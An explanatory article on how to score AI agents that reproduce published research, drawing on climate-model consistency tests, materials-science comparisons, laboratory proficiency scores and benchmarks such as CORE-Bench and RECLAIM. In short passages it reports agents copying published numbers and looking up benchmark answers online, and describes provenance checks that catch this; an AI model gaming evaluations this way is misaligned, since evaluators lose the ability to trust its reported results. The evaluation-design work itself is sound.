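# Scoring AI agents that reproduce published results when the source does not determine the answer

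## What a mismatch with a published result can mean

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files, and work through a long task without a person directing each step. Researchers increasingly test agents by asking them to reproduce published scientific results. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) compares the agent's number with the published one and counts the matches. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The agent may have made a mistake, but there are at least four other explanations, and one small case has examples of all four.

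A 2014 study by the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan examined whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to recompute 72 coefficients from two of the study's tables using the same survey data. When Claude Code had a description of the statistical model but not the original code, it matched on average fewer than 1% of the table cells exactly, but got the direction and significance of the effect right in 92.5% of them. An exact match required the same effect size and z-score to three decimals and the same stars marking statistical significance. When the agents also had the original code, both matched either 71 or all 72 cells (the paper gives both figures).

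Most of the misses that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected trace back to details Brady and Finnigan did not report. In the 1996 survey, a household income of 999,996 means "no answer". Neither the article nor its supplement explains how to handle this code, and an agent that leaves it in as a number treats people who did not answer as having that income. This choice and three similar ones changed the number of respondents in the analysis by up to about 1,000 for a single outcome. Software probably mattered too, because the original analysis ran in Stata, a commercial statistics package, and some agent runs seem to have used Python routines whose results differ from Stata's in the third decimal. Chance also mattered a good deal. Two Codex runs matched at least 95.8% of the effect sizes and z-scores, while other runs with identical materials matched almost none. One published cell also contradicts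 the table's legend, since it gives 1.128 two stars when its z-score of 2.458 warrants only one.

The *reference result* is the value a benchmark scores the agent against, usually the published one. One cause of a mismatch is a *specification gap*, a choice that affects the result but that the material given to the agent does not settle, such as how to treat 999,996. Another is a *toolchain difference*, the change in a result when the same analysis runs on a different *toolchain* (the software, versions, settings and hardware that turn an analysis into numbers). A third is *run-to-run variation*, the spread of results when the same agent repeats the same task.

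### Kinds of reproduction

People use "reproduction" for several activities, and a mismatch means something different in each. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) uses "reproducibility" only for tests on the original data and "replicability" only for tests on new data, and divides the two into five types.

In computational reproducibility, someone reruns the original code on the original data. This involves no new analytic choices, so a different number suggests a software problem, a missing file or an error in the article. In what Dreber and Johannesson call recreate reproducibility, the analyst has the data and the article but works without the code. Writing new code from the article's description is called *re-implementation*, and specification gaps in that description can cause a mismatch. In *Read the Paper, Write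 the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement 48 social-science papers. The text of one paper omits which numeric code in the data means "Democrat". One agent assumed 100 and another 200. The correct code was 200, but the text gave no reason to prefer it.

Robustness reproducibility uses the same data but deliberately switches to another defensible analysis. A different answer shows how much the conclusion depends on the analyst, so it would be odd to mark it as an error. The last two types, direct and conceptual replicability, need new data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted 274 such replications and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151. The other 123 don't indicate that the replicators were incompetent, since the original claim may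 not hold in new data.

Most benchmarks for agents are of the first two types. In these benchmarks, a *reproduction* is an attempt to obtain a published result again from the same data or, if outsiders cannot get the data, from a simulation of the same setup.

### The five parts of a gap

Let θ be the value that the original analysis gives when someone carries it out and prints it without mistakes. The reference result is θ plus some error *e*, which may be a misprint, a bug in the original code or the luck of the original run. The agent's result on run *i* is θ plus four other terms, so the gap between the two is

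$$y_i - y_{\text{ref}} = a + s + t + r_i - e$$

Here *a* is agent error, a departure from what the material specifies. Kohler and colleagues give an example in which an agent filled a table's columns from the wrong arms of an experiment, although its instructions distinguished between the arms. *s* is the effect of filling specification gaps differently from the original researchers, *t* is the toolchain difference, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of chance on that run. The reference error has a minus sign because a published value that is too high makes a correct agent's result look too low.

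A single run gives one equation with five unknowns, so different combinations of errors can produce the same gap. A gap of 12 could be 12 points of agent error, or 20 points of toolchain difference partly offset by 8 points of agent error in the opposite direction. A gap of zero is ambiguous too, because two mistakes can cancel or the agent can copy the published number. Kohler and colleagues often saw copying in early versions of their setup, when agents still had access to the results. The two near-perfect Codex runs on the immigration study also had the published table available, so the match alone does not show how they got their numbers. For this reason, many benchmarks add a *provenance check*, an inspection of files and logs to see whether a submitted number came from a real computation. This is often done by an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or audits the agent's work.

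The terms in this sum cannot always be separated cleanly. If an agent fills the same specification gap differently in different runs, part of *s* appears as run-to-run variation, and Alizadeh and colleagues think this happened with the survey codes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly divides the variation in benchmark scores into task, agent, environment and scorer, with ambiguous instructions under the task and random sampling under the agent. The hardest terms to separate are *a* and *s*. Every specialist may know a convention that no article states, and whether an agent that misses it has made an error depends on what one expects an agent to know.

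### Comparisons that separate the parts

*Attribution* means assigning a mismatch to a cause. The obvious method is to read the agent's code next to the original and find where they differ. This finds real differences fairly reliably but is much worse at identifying their cause. Kohler and colleagues had a language model do the comparison and human reviewers check its findings. The reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were real, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of the 49 and were unsure about ten more. When two people judged the same 27 cases, they agreed on the cause verdict in 13. Changing the LLM judge from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of differences blamed on the agent from 32.6% to 44.6% on the same cases.

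Experiments do better, because each can hold most of the sum still and change one part.

Running the agent repeatedly on the same task measures *r*. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers. The letter grades for whole tables were fairly stable, but between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, the usual half-width of a 95% confidence interval. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software-repair tasks and found that whole-benchmark scores also varied, by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

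One can measure *t* without an agent by running a finished analysis on another toolchain with every choice in it unchanged. Measurement laboratories have formal scores for this comparison.

One can measure *s* by supplying the missing detail and seeing how far the agent's answer moves. The immigration study comes close to this, since adding the code took Claude Code from under 1% to essentially 100%. But besides settling the treatment of 999,996, the code fixes the estimation routine and the rounding and spares the agent most of the programming, so the jump mixes *s* with *t* and *a*. Supplying one missing rule at a time would take longer but would separate these effects better.

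Checking for a reference error requires someone else to rerun the original code. Kohler and colleagues met this requirement by using only papers that the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions by people, had already classed as fully reproducible.

The agent's result can also be compared with an *expert baseline*, which is the result a human specialist obtains on the same task, with or without AI help. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) obtained one in *Collider-Bench* for particle-physics searches whose public descriptions do not determine a unique answer. If several experts work from the same text with the same tools, the spread of their results shows how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Their average distance from the reference result estimates the part of the mismatch they share with the agent, which comes from the toolchain, gaps that nobody outside the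 original team could fill, and any errors in the publication.

Without a reproduction by hand on the same computers, it can be impossible to tell why an agent's result differs from the published one. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers. In 76 of the 400 agent-paper pairings, the agent followed a faithful procedure throughout but its result was too far from the published number. Nobody had done such a reproduction for those papers, so Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate agent error from the effects of random seeds and hardware.

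### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A paper reports a value of 100. Three experts work from the paper with publicly available software and get 88, 91 and 94. An agent with the same paper and software gets 70, 74 and 78 in three runs.

The reference result scores 100, the experts average 91, and the agent averages 74. Even competent people fall 9 points short, whatever the cause, so those 9 points are a poor reason to mark the agent down. The other 17 points of the agent's 26-point shortfall are the gap between the agent and the experts.

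Could the 17 be luck? The experts' results have a standard deviation of 3 and the agent's a standard deviation of 4. With three results on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{3} + \frac{4^2}{3}} = \sqrt{8.33} \approx 2.9$$

and 17 divided by 2.9 is about 5.9. Even allowing for so few results, a difference that large would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred times if the agent and the experts were really aiming at the same value. Chance is a poor explanation.

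More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not close the gap. The random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 300 runs instead of three would cut the uncertainty in the agent's average from 2.3 to about 0.2. The average would still be somewhere near 74. Averaging does not reduce a systematic offset, such as a wrong default that the agent picks every time, a rounding rule built into the software or a misprint in the paper. Chance variation in the original run also becomes a systematic offset, because the published number is fixed and shifts every comparison with it by the same amount.

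The 17 points may not be agent error, because an unstated convention could also produce them. Suppose people in this field always discard the first tenth of the data, and no paper mentions it because everyone learned it as a student. The experts would do it without thinking and the agent would not. The experts' agreement with one another would then show only that they had similar training, and the 17 points would be the result of a specification gap that affects outsiders. One can test this by writing the convention into the instructions and running the agent again. If its average rises to about 91, the convention was the cause, and if it stays at 74, the agent is doing something else wrong.

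Whether the agent should be marked down for not knowing the convention depends on the claim being tested. This is a real shortcoming if the claim is that an agent can stand in for a specialist, but it matters much less if the claim is that an agent can carry out a fully described analysis.

### Scores and capability claims

People draw large conclusions from these scores. Salunkhe and colleagues note that discussions of self-improving AI systems mention reproduction as something such a system would have to manage before doing original research. The score depends heavily on the *tolerance*, the largest distance from the reference result that a benchmark counts as a success. Reproducibility rates for human work also depend heavily on the tolerance. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 143 papers using the original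 data and rated 53.6% of them precisely reproducible. The figure rises to 73.5% when results within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original P value also count.

For Claude Code on the immigration study, the corresponding range is from under 1% to 92.5%, and neither end measures the agent fairly. The low figure includes mismatches caused by an undocumented survey code and probably by Stata's decimals. Under the criterion behind the high figure, an analysis run on the wrong respondents still counts as a match if the effect has the same direction and significance stars. Guessing also scores well under loose criteria. In the papers that Kohler and colleagues used, calling every coefficient positive would get the sign right 68% of the time, only 7 percentage points below their weakest agent's 75%.

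The *noise floor* is the disagreement to expect even from a correct reproduction, given chance and toolchain differences. A tolerance below it fails competent work and understates what agents can do. In the invented example, a tolerance of 5 fails all three experts. A tolerance of 10 passes two experts and none of the agent's runs. A tolerance of 30 passes all the experts and all the agent's runs, including the one that returned 70, and so overstates what the agent can do.

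## How much results differ when only the software changes

Setting a tolerance above the noise floor requires knowing how high the floor is, a problem climate modellers faced long before there were AI agents. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), a global climate model centred at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), had about 1.5 million lines of code by 2015. Two identical runs on the same machine give bit-for-bit identical output, but a new machine or a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) rounds some numbers differently. Because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic, these tiny differences grow until the two runs have different weather. Modellers then have to decide whether the new set-up contains a bug or just rounds differently.

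The old procedure for checking a climate model on a new machine was to simulate several hundred years, typically 400, and ask a senior climate scientist to compare the output with that of a trusted machine. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with a statistical test that needs three one-year runs on the new machine.

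### The climate consistency test

For the first step of the test, Baker and colleagues ran the model 151 times, each for one simulated year, on Yellowstone, a supercomputer at NCAR. The runs differed only in a random change to the starting air temperatures, of the order of 10<sup>-14</sup>. This change is too small to be meaningful, so the spread among the runs shows how much the model's output varies by chance.

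They then reduced each run to 120 numbers, the global annual averages of 120 atmospheric variables. Checking each number separately would be misleading because many of the variables move together, so a single disturbance could show up as dozens of failures. Principal component analysis avoids this by replacing the variables with weighted combinations that are uncorrelated across the 151 runs. It also reveals unusual combinations of values. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain with no clouds, where each value could be normal on its own but the pair would be very strange.

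The test uses the first 50 components. A component fails in a new run if its score is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The new set-up fails overall if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three new runs.

One can work out how often this rule fails a correct set-up. A normally distributed score is more than two standard deviations from its mean with probability *q* = 0.0455. The probability that a given component fails at least two runs out of three is

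$$p = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3 \approx 0.006$$

and with *N* independent components, the probability that three or more of them do so is

$$F(N) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

For 50 components this comes to about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues chose their settings by simulation, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

### New compilers, new machines and planted errors

Baker and colleagues checked the test on five changes they expected to be harmless, including two other compilers and a version with compiler optimisation switched off. All five passed, with at most two components failing. They also tried eleven changes to physical settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate. Ten of these failed, most by a wide margin. Lowering a dust-emission factor from 0.55 to 0.45 made 9 components fail, and a change to how rain forms over the ocean made 45 fail.

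The test missed the eleventh, a 10% cut in a setting that controls how strongly the model smooths out small-scale motion. The change mostly affects extremes, such as heavy precipitation, which don't show up in a global annual average.

Of nine set-ups on other computers, six passed and three failed narrowly, with four or five failing components. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of the three, Mira and Blue Waters, some repeats passed and others failed. The ensemble varied only the starting temperature, so it may have been too narrow to represent everything the modellers would accept as the same climate. In *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (2016), Milroy, Baker and colleagues proposed an ensemble that also covers variation from compilers and harmless code changes. This test deliberately accepts larger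 differences, since some variation from the toolchain now counts as normal.

Later work traced the trouble on Mira to a processor instruction called fused multiply-add, which does a multiplication and an addition with one rounding step instead of two. *Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect on a machine at the University of Colorado, where the failure rate was 77.2% with the instruction on and 0.0% with it off. In theory, the single rounding is more accurate, but the test can show only that two set-ups differ, not which is right.

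It has also found real bugs. An early version failed decisively on Mira but passed on every other machine, and the investigation found an error in the cloud code that appeared only on computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. In another case, developers installed a new sea-ice module that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged. About 20 components failed under each of three compilers, and the developers found several errors. Nobody explained a third case, in which a newer compiler at an aggressive optimisation level made 38 components fail. Baker and colleagues decided that avoiding that compiler was a better use of time than finding the cause.

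### The floor depends on what one measures

Milroy and colleagues then shortened the runs from a simulated year to nine time steps, or four and a half simulated hours, which cut the computation by a factor of about 70. They made 30 runs of each changed model and applied the pass rule to all 4,060 possible groups of three. The short and long tests nearly always agreed.

| Change to the model | Failure rate after nine steps | Failure rate after one year |
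|---|---|---|
| 10% less small-scale smoothing | 100% | 33.0% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no light | 96.3% | 12.8% |
| Different random-number generator | 99.4% | 4.7% |
| Surfaces north of 57°N reflect no light | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Far faster drainage of deep soil | 0.1% | 30.7% |

The smoothing change that the annual test missed is obvious after nine time steps, and so is the glacier change, although it affects only 0.36% of the grid cells. But the short test also fails a swap of random-number generators, which should make no difference to the climate. Milroy and colleagues designed the last two changes so that the short test would not detect them. The runs start on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sunlight to reflect, so an error in reflectivity there has no effect until spring.

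The floor therefore depends on the output, how it is averaged and over what period. A tolerance that suits the annual mean may be much too loose or too strict for another number from the same model.

CESM has included the test since 2016, and the 2025 version shows that setting a reliable floor takes a lot of work. CESM 2.3 has 275 usable output variables, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues needed 130 components to cover 95% of their variation. With that many components, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%, so they widened the accepted range from 2 to 2.24 standard deviations. They also recommend an ensemble of 1,800 runs, because in a small ensemble the estimated spread of the minor components is too low and correct runs fail too often.

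Price-Broncucia and colleagues also planted a common programming mistake in a second atmospheric model, MPAS-A. They rewrote a short piece of code twice, once correctly and once with a count that was off by one. Comparing each version directly with the original barely distinguished them. The typical wind difference was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one. The consistency test, which compares output with the model's own variability, failed the correct version 0.22% of the time and the faulty one 100% of the time. It also caught every 10% change to any of four physical settings, but for most of those settings it became unreliable somewhere between a 10% and a 1% change.

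### Forty ways to calculate the same crystal

The climate test needs a trusted program that people can run many times. Without one, researchers can compare several independent programs. Materials scientists did this for density functional theory, which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. In practice the method requires an approximation for part of the interaction between electrons, and PBE (Perdew-Burke-Ernzerhof) is a common choice. Once everyone uses PBE and the same crystal, the equations have a definite answer, and any disagreement comes from how each program solves them. Some programs treat every electron, while others save time by treating only the outer ones and using a *pseudopotential* to stand in for the rest of the atom.

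Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012), in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, introduced a measure of the disagreement called delta. Each program calculates the energy of a crystal at a range of volumes, which gives a curve with its minimum at the crystal's natural volume *V*<sub>0</sub>. After lining up the minimum energies of two programs' curves, one takes the root-mean-square gap between them over volumes within 6% of *V*<sub>0</sub>:

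$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.12\,V_0}\int_{0.94V_0}^{1.06V_0}\bigl[E_a(V)-E_b(V)\bigr]^2\,dV}$$

Averaging over a set of crystals gives one number for a pair of programs, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Lejaeghere and colleagues found a delta of 1.9 meV per atom for VASP and 3.3 for GPAW, both compared with WIEN2k, an all-electron program. For scale, a rough calculation for a metal about as stiff as copper gives a delta of 1.8 meV per atom when two curves have the same shape but their natural volumes differ by half a percent.

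*Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (2016) extended this to a community-wide comparison of 15 programs on 71 crystals of pure elements. The programs used 40 different pseudopotentials or ways of representing the electrons, so the study effectively compared 40 methods. Recent methods agreed very well, with differences between pairs about as large as those between high-precision experiments, while older methods agreed less well. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mainstream programs had not agreed nearly so well a decade earlier.

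This agreement is about the solution of the equations. All 40 methods could agree and still be wrong about a real crystal, because PBE is an approximation. Bosoni and colleagues call agreement with the exact theoretical result *precision* and agreement with experiment *accuracy*. A reproduction benchmark usually measures something closer to precision.

The 2016 agreement was for pure elements, which are easy to compare but chemically limited. Bosoni and colleagues therefore built a larger reference set of 960 crystals, including six oxides of each of 96 elements, and checked it between two all-electron programs. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) applied delta in four programs to a class of approximations that requires more computation, because those calculations involve extra numerical shortcuts and the 2016 agreement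 might not hold for them.

Differences in settings can also make programs that otherwise agree give different results. Projects that automatically calculate the properties of thousands of materials use preset workflows. Lu, Li and Reimers (2025), in *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, examined how differences between these workflows affect the band gap, the energy range that electrons in a material cannot occupy. They recommend computing the band gap on a structure optimised by the same procedure, with a sufficiently fine integration grid. If a paper doesn't report the grid, anyone re-implementing the calculation has to choose one, and the small difference between two carefully matched programs is a poor guide to how far the new result may be from the published one.

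### When the reference is uncertain too

Testing laboratories have a similar problem, since they measure the same sample with different equipment and nobody knows its true value exactly. Their vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO 5725. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one operator measures identical samples by the same method, with the same equipment, in one laboratory within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different operators in different laboratories use the same method on identical samples with their own equipment. If *s<sub>r</sub>* is the standard deviation under the first set of conditions and *s<sub>L</sub>* the standard deviation between laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation is

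$$s_R = \sqrt{s_L^2 + s_r^2}$$

For example, if *s<sub>r</sub>* is 3 and *s<sub>L</sub>* is 4, then *s<sub>R</sub>* is 5. A laboratory that looked only at its own repeats would expect a spread of 3 and underestimate how much results vary across laboratories.

An agent's run-to-run variation roughly corresponds to repeatability. Reproducibility in this sense is narrower than in economics, because every laboratory follows the same written method. Two analysts who fill a gap in the specification differently are no longer using the same method.

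To score one laboratory against a reference value, ISO (2022) includes the zeta score and the E<sub>n</sub> score in its standard 13528. Let *x* be the laboratory's result, *x*<sub>ref</sub> the reference value and *u* the standard uncertainty of each. Then

$$\zeta = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{u^2(x) + u^2(x_{\text{ref}})}} \qquad\qquad E_n = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U^2(x) + U^2(x_{\text{ref}})}}$$

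where *U* is an expanded uncertainty, usually 2*u*, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet for laboratories, gives the usual limits. A zeta score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in size is unacceptable. An E<sub>n</sub> score must be smaller than 1 in size.

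Suppose the reference value is 50.0 with a standard uncertainty of 1.2, and a laboratory reports 54.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.9. The combined uncertainty is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5, so zeta is 4.0/1.5 ≈ 2.7, which is a warning. The expanded uncertainties are 2.4 and 1.8, which combine to 3.0, so E<sub>n</sub> is about 1.3 and the laboratory fails. Treating the reference value as exact would raise zeta to 4.0/0.9 ≈ 4.4, which greatly overstates the disagreement.

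Both scores have a weakness, because a laboratory can improve them by reporting more uncertainty. With a standard uncertainty of 3.0 instead of 0.9, the same result of 54.0 gets a zeta of 1.2 and passes. The older z score avoids this by dividing by a standard deviation that the comparison's organiser chooses, which makes it more like a benchmark's fixed tolerance.

### Using these methods on agents

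The climate test applies most directly when an agent translates a program that still runs. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that converted the climate model NICAM from Fortran to C++. Tests fed the same inputs to the old and new versions of each routine and compared the outputs. The researchers then compared ten-day simulations from the finished model with an ensemble from the Fortran original, measuring each difference in units of the ensemble's spread. They based this comparison on the CESM test but left out its principal components and pass rule. They also kept the comparison out of the agent's working loop so that the agent could not tune its code to it.

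A published paper usually reports one number from one run. If its code is available, a benchmark's designers can rerun it with new random seeds and a different toolchain to estimate a floor for that task, meaning how much results vary without any agent error. This takes computing time, but it would have helped with the machine-learning papers for which Salunkhe and colleagues could not distinguish agent error from the effects of seeds and hardware. Designers can sometimes isolate the effect of one part of a toolchain, for example by removing the detector simulator from a collider analysis or by comparing official cancer-trend software with an approximation of it.

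Without the code, the only option left is to compare independent implementations, as the materials scientists did. Several runs of one agent are a poor substitute, since they can all use the same wrong default. The materials scientists had agreed on the equations before comparing answers, but people who re-implement a paper that leaves out details may be solving different problems.

An agent's run-to-run spread is the wrong uncertainty to use in the zeta score, because an erratic agent would then pass more easily than a steady one. The standard errors printed in papers are also wrong when the agent has the original data. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and an agent gets 0.60 with the same standard error, zeta is about 0.7, which passes comfortably. But those standard errors describe how the estimate would vary with a new sample of people, and both analyses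 used the same people, so a correct recalculation should differ by far less than 0.10.

Even when the floor is measured well, real errors smaller than the floor will pass, as the smoothing change did in the annual climate test. Benchmark designers could find out how large such errors can be by introducing them deliberately, as climate modellers do. They would take a correct reproduction, drop a filter or swap two columns, and check whether the scoring rule still passes it.

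## Machine-learning papers with and without released code

Rerunning released code is the most direct way to see how much a result varies. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) did this in *CORE-Bench* for 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers came from Code Ocean, a website where researchers share code, data and the software needed to run them. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code they could run successfully.

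An agent had to run a paper's code and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a model after ten rounds of training. It passed on a paper only if all its answers were right. At the hardest of three levels, it got the code, the data and a README file, and had to install the software and work out which command to run. The best agent in 2024 passed on 21% of the papers at this level.

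### Setting the tolerance from repeated runs

Siegel and colleagues ran each program three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. If *n* runs have average *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the usual interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where *t*<sub>*n*−1</sub> is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs it is 4.30, so the interval extends 4.97 standard deviations to each side. Suppose that three runs give accuracies of 80.1%, 80.4% and 80.7%. Their standard deviation is 0.3, and any answer from 78.9% to 81.9% passes. The interval is wide because three runs are a poor guide to the spread. Ten runs with the same average and standard deviation would narrow it to between 79.7% and 81.1%.

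The reference result comes from these reruns rather than the article, so a misprint in the article cannot cause an agent to fail. Because the agent has the code, it also has few gaps in the specification to fill. The interval allows for chance variation, but it covers toolchain differences only if they appeared among the three runs.

The answers to 164 of the benchmark's 181 questions do not vary by chance, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. This turned out to be too strict. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 45 test papers at the hardest level and found errors in 15 of the tasks. In seven, the grading could reject a correct answer. For example, one program wrote an accuracy in full to a text file and in rounded form to a figure. The reference result came from the figure, so an agent that read the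 text file failed. Another four tasks were unsolvable, for instance because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong reference result. In the worst case, the bad grading, the unsolvable tasks and the wrong reference would have limited a flawless agent to 33 of the 45 papers, or 73%.

Nicholas Carlini had already reached a near-perfect score with Claude Code after correcting a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues changed the grading to accept tiny floating-point differences, unrounded versions of a rounded reference result, and more than one answer where several are right.

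They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve without reproducing anything. One question was about the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colour order. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) inspected agents' logs on CORE-Bench and three other benchmarks and found that agents took many shortcuts, including looking up a benchmark's answers online.

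The best agent passed all 39 papers in the corrected set, and several others missed only one. With working code available, most of the remaining failures were clearly the agents' own. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from ten combinations of model and *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. In 18 cases the agent calculated the wrong quantity, and in 17 it ran out of time. Only three failures came from rounding or the format of the answer. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of the papers in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, which Siegel and colleagues had written for the benchmark. Agents passed 95.2% of the time when they made a targeted fix to the original code and 67.8% when they gave up on it and rewrote it.

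### Removing functions from working code

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, measured how quickly success falls as more of the code is deleted. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four papers that other researchers had already replicated. Kim and colleagues chose 85 functions (named blocks of code, here averaging 26 lines) from the four papers' code and deleted one or more at a time. The agent got the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. Every result had to be within 5% of what the original code produces with the same commands.

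This design varies the amount of information while keeping the papers and the reference results fixed. It also keeps toolchain differences small, because the agent uses software that Kim and colleagues had already installed and tested.

With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models passed almost none. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these pass rates are out of date, but the pattern of decline is still informative. Much of the decline comes from having to get every missing function right. A model that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time if its successes were independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's observed 9.6% is lower, perhaps because tasks with two missing functions also have more experiments to pass. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same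 calculation gives 10.1%, and the observed rate was 9.6%.

Many of the failures were not caused by gaps in the paper. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, and an agent can see that its program has crashed however vague the paper is. When only one function was missing, GPT-4o did fairly well even without the paper, presumably because the surrounding code settled most of the choices. The paper became more important as more functions were missing, so an omission in its text would also matter more.

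Kim and colleagues also gave models five attempts at each task with one missing function. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with one attempt and 48.2% when the best of five counted. So run-to-run variation accounts for its failures on about 13% of the tasks, which it failed in one run and passed in another with the same paper, code and tolerance.

### Papers as their authors released them

In AutoExperiment and PaperBench, the benchmark's designers decide what is missing, and PaperBench withholds all of the authors' code. In RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, what is missing depends on what each paper's authors released. The papers come from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. A language model sorted 1,000 papers by what their authors had released, people checked the evidence for a pool of 200, and the final 100 were drawn from that pool.

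The papers fall into three tiers. The 34 Run papers come with code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the agent only has to run the code. The 33 Retrain papers come without weights, so the agent has to train the model first. The 33 Reimplement papers come without code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper's description.

Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper as the target. It came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For SharpZO, a method of adapting image-recognition models, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent gets the paper, the target value and links to the released material, but has to work out the exact settings itself.

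For 62 of the 100 papers, the target is a single number. The tolerance is the one the paper's authors stated, or 5% of the target if they stated none. For SharpZO, a 5% tolerance allows any result from 75.4% to 83.4%. For another 21 papers, the agent's result must beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it must reach a threshold.

The agent knows the target and could simply report it, so every run goes through a provenance check. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to the command that produced it and can recalculate the number from saved output, but never reruns the experiment. It gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A number copied from the paper or typed into the code scores zero.

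Three people also graded all 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's decisions about which runs were reproductions had an F1 score of 0.82 against theirs. Both missed reproductions and false ones lower this score. The judge accepted 73 runs. If the people had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted about 60 of the same runs and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected.

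The best agent in each tier reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rate in the Run tier, tied with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in Retrain, and came just behind it in Reimplement. The other agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent tried each paper at most once. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest models can do. The top scores on CORE-Bench came from Claude and GPT models, so the drop from nearly 100% there to 41% here can't be attributed to harder papers.

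The tiers contain different papers, which makes them harder to compare than the versions of a task in AutoExperiment. The Reimplement tier has eight of the twelve papers that need the most computing, and the Run tier has none. The agents succeeded in only one of their 48 attempts at those twelve papers, but leaving all twelve out hardly changes the comparison between tiers. The success rate across all four agents would be about 23% in the Run tier, 24% or 25% in Retrain, and 12% or 13% in Reimplement.

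### Faithful runs that missed the tolerance

The judge confirmed 73 of the 400 agent-paper pairings (18%) as reproductions. Another 76 were faithful runs that landed outside the tolerance. If all 76 missed only because of random seeds or hardware, the agents did competent work in 149 cases (37%). A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and a different seed changes the course of training.

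| Tier | Pairings | Confirmed | Faithful but outside tolerance | Rate if none of these count | Rate if all of these count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 136 | 31 | 24 | 23% | 40% |
| Retrain | 132 | 29 | 37 | 22% | 50% |
| Reimplement | 132 | 13 | 15 | 10% | 21% |
| All | 400 | 73 | 76 | 18% | 37% |

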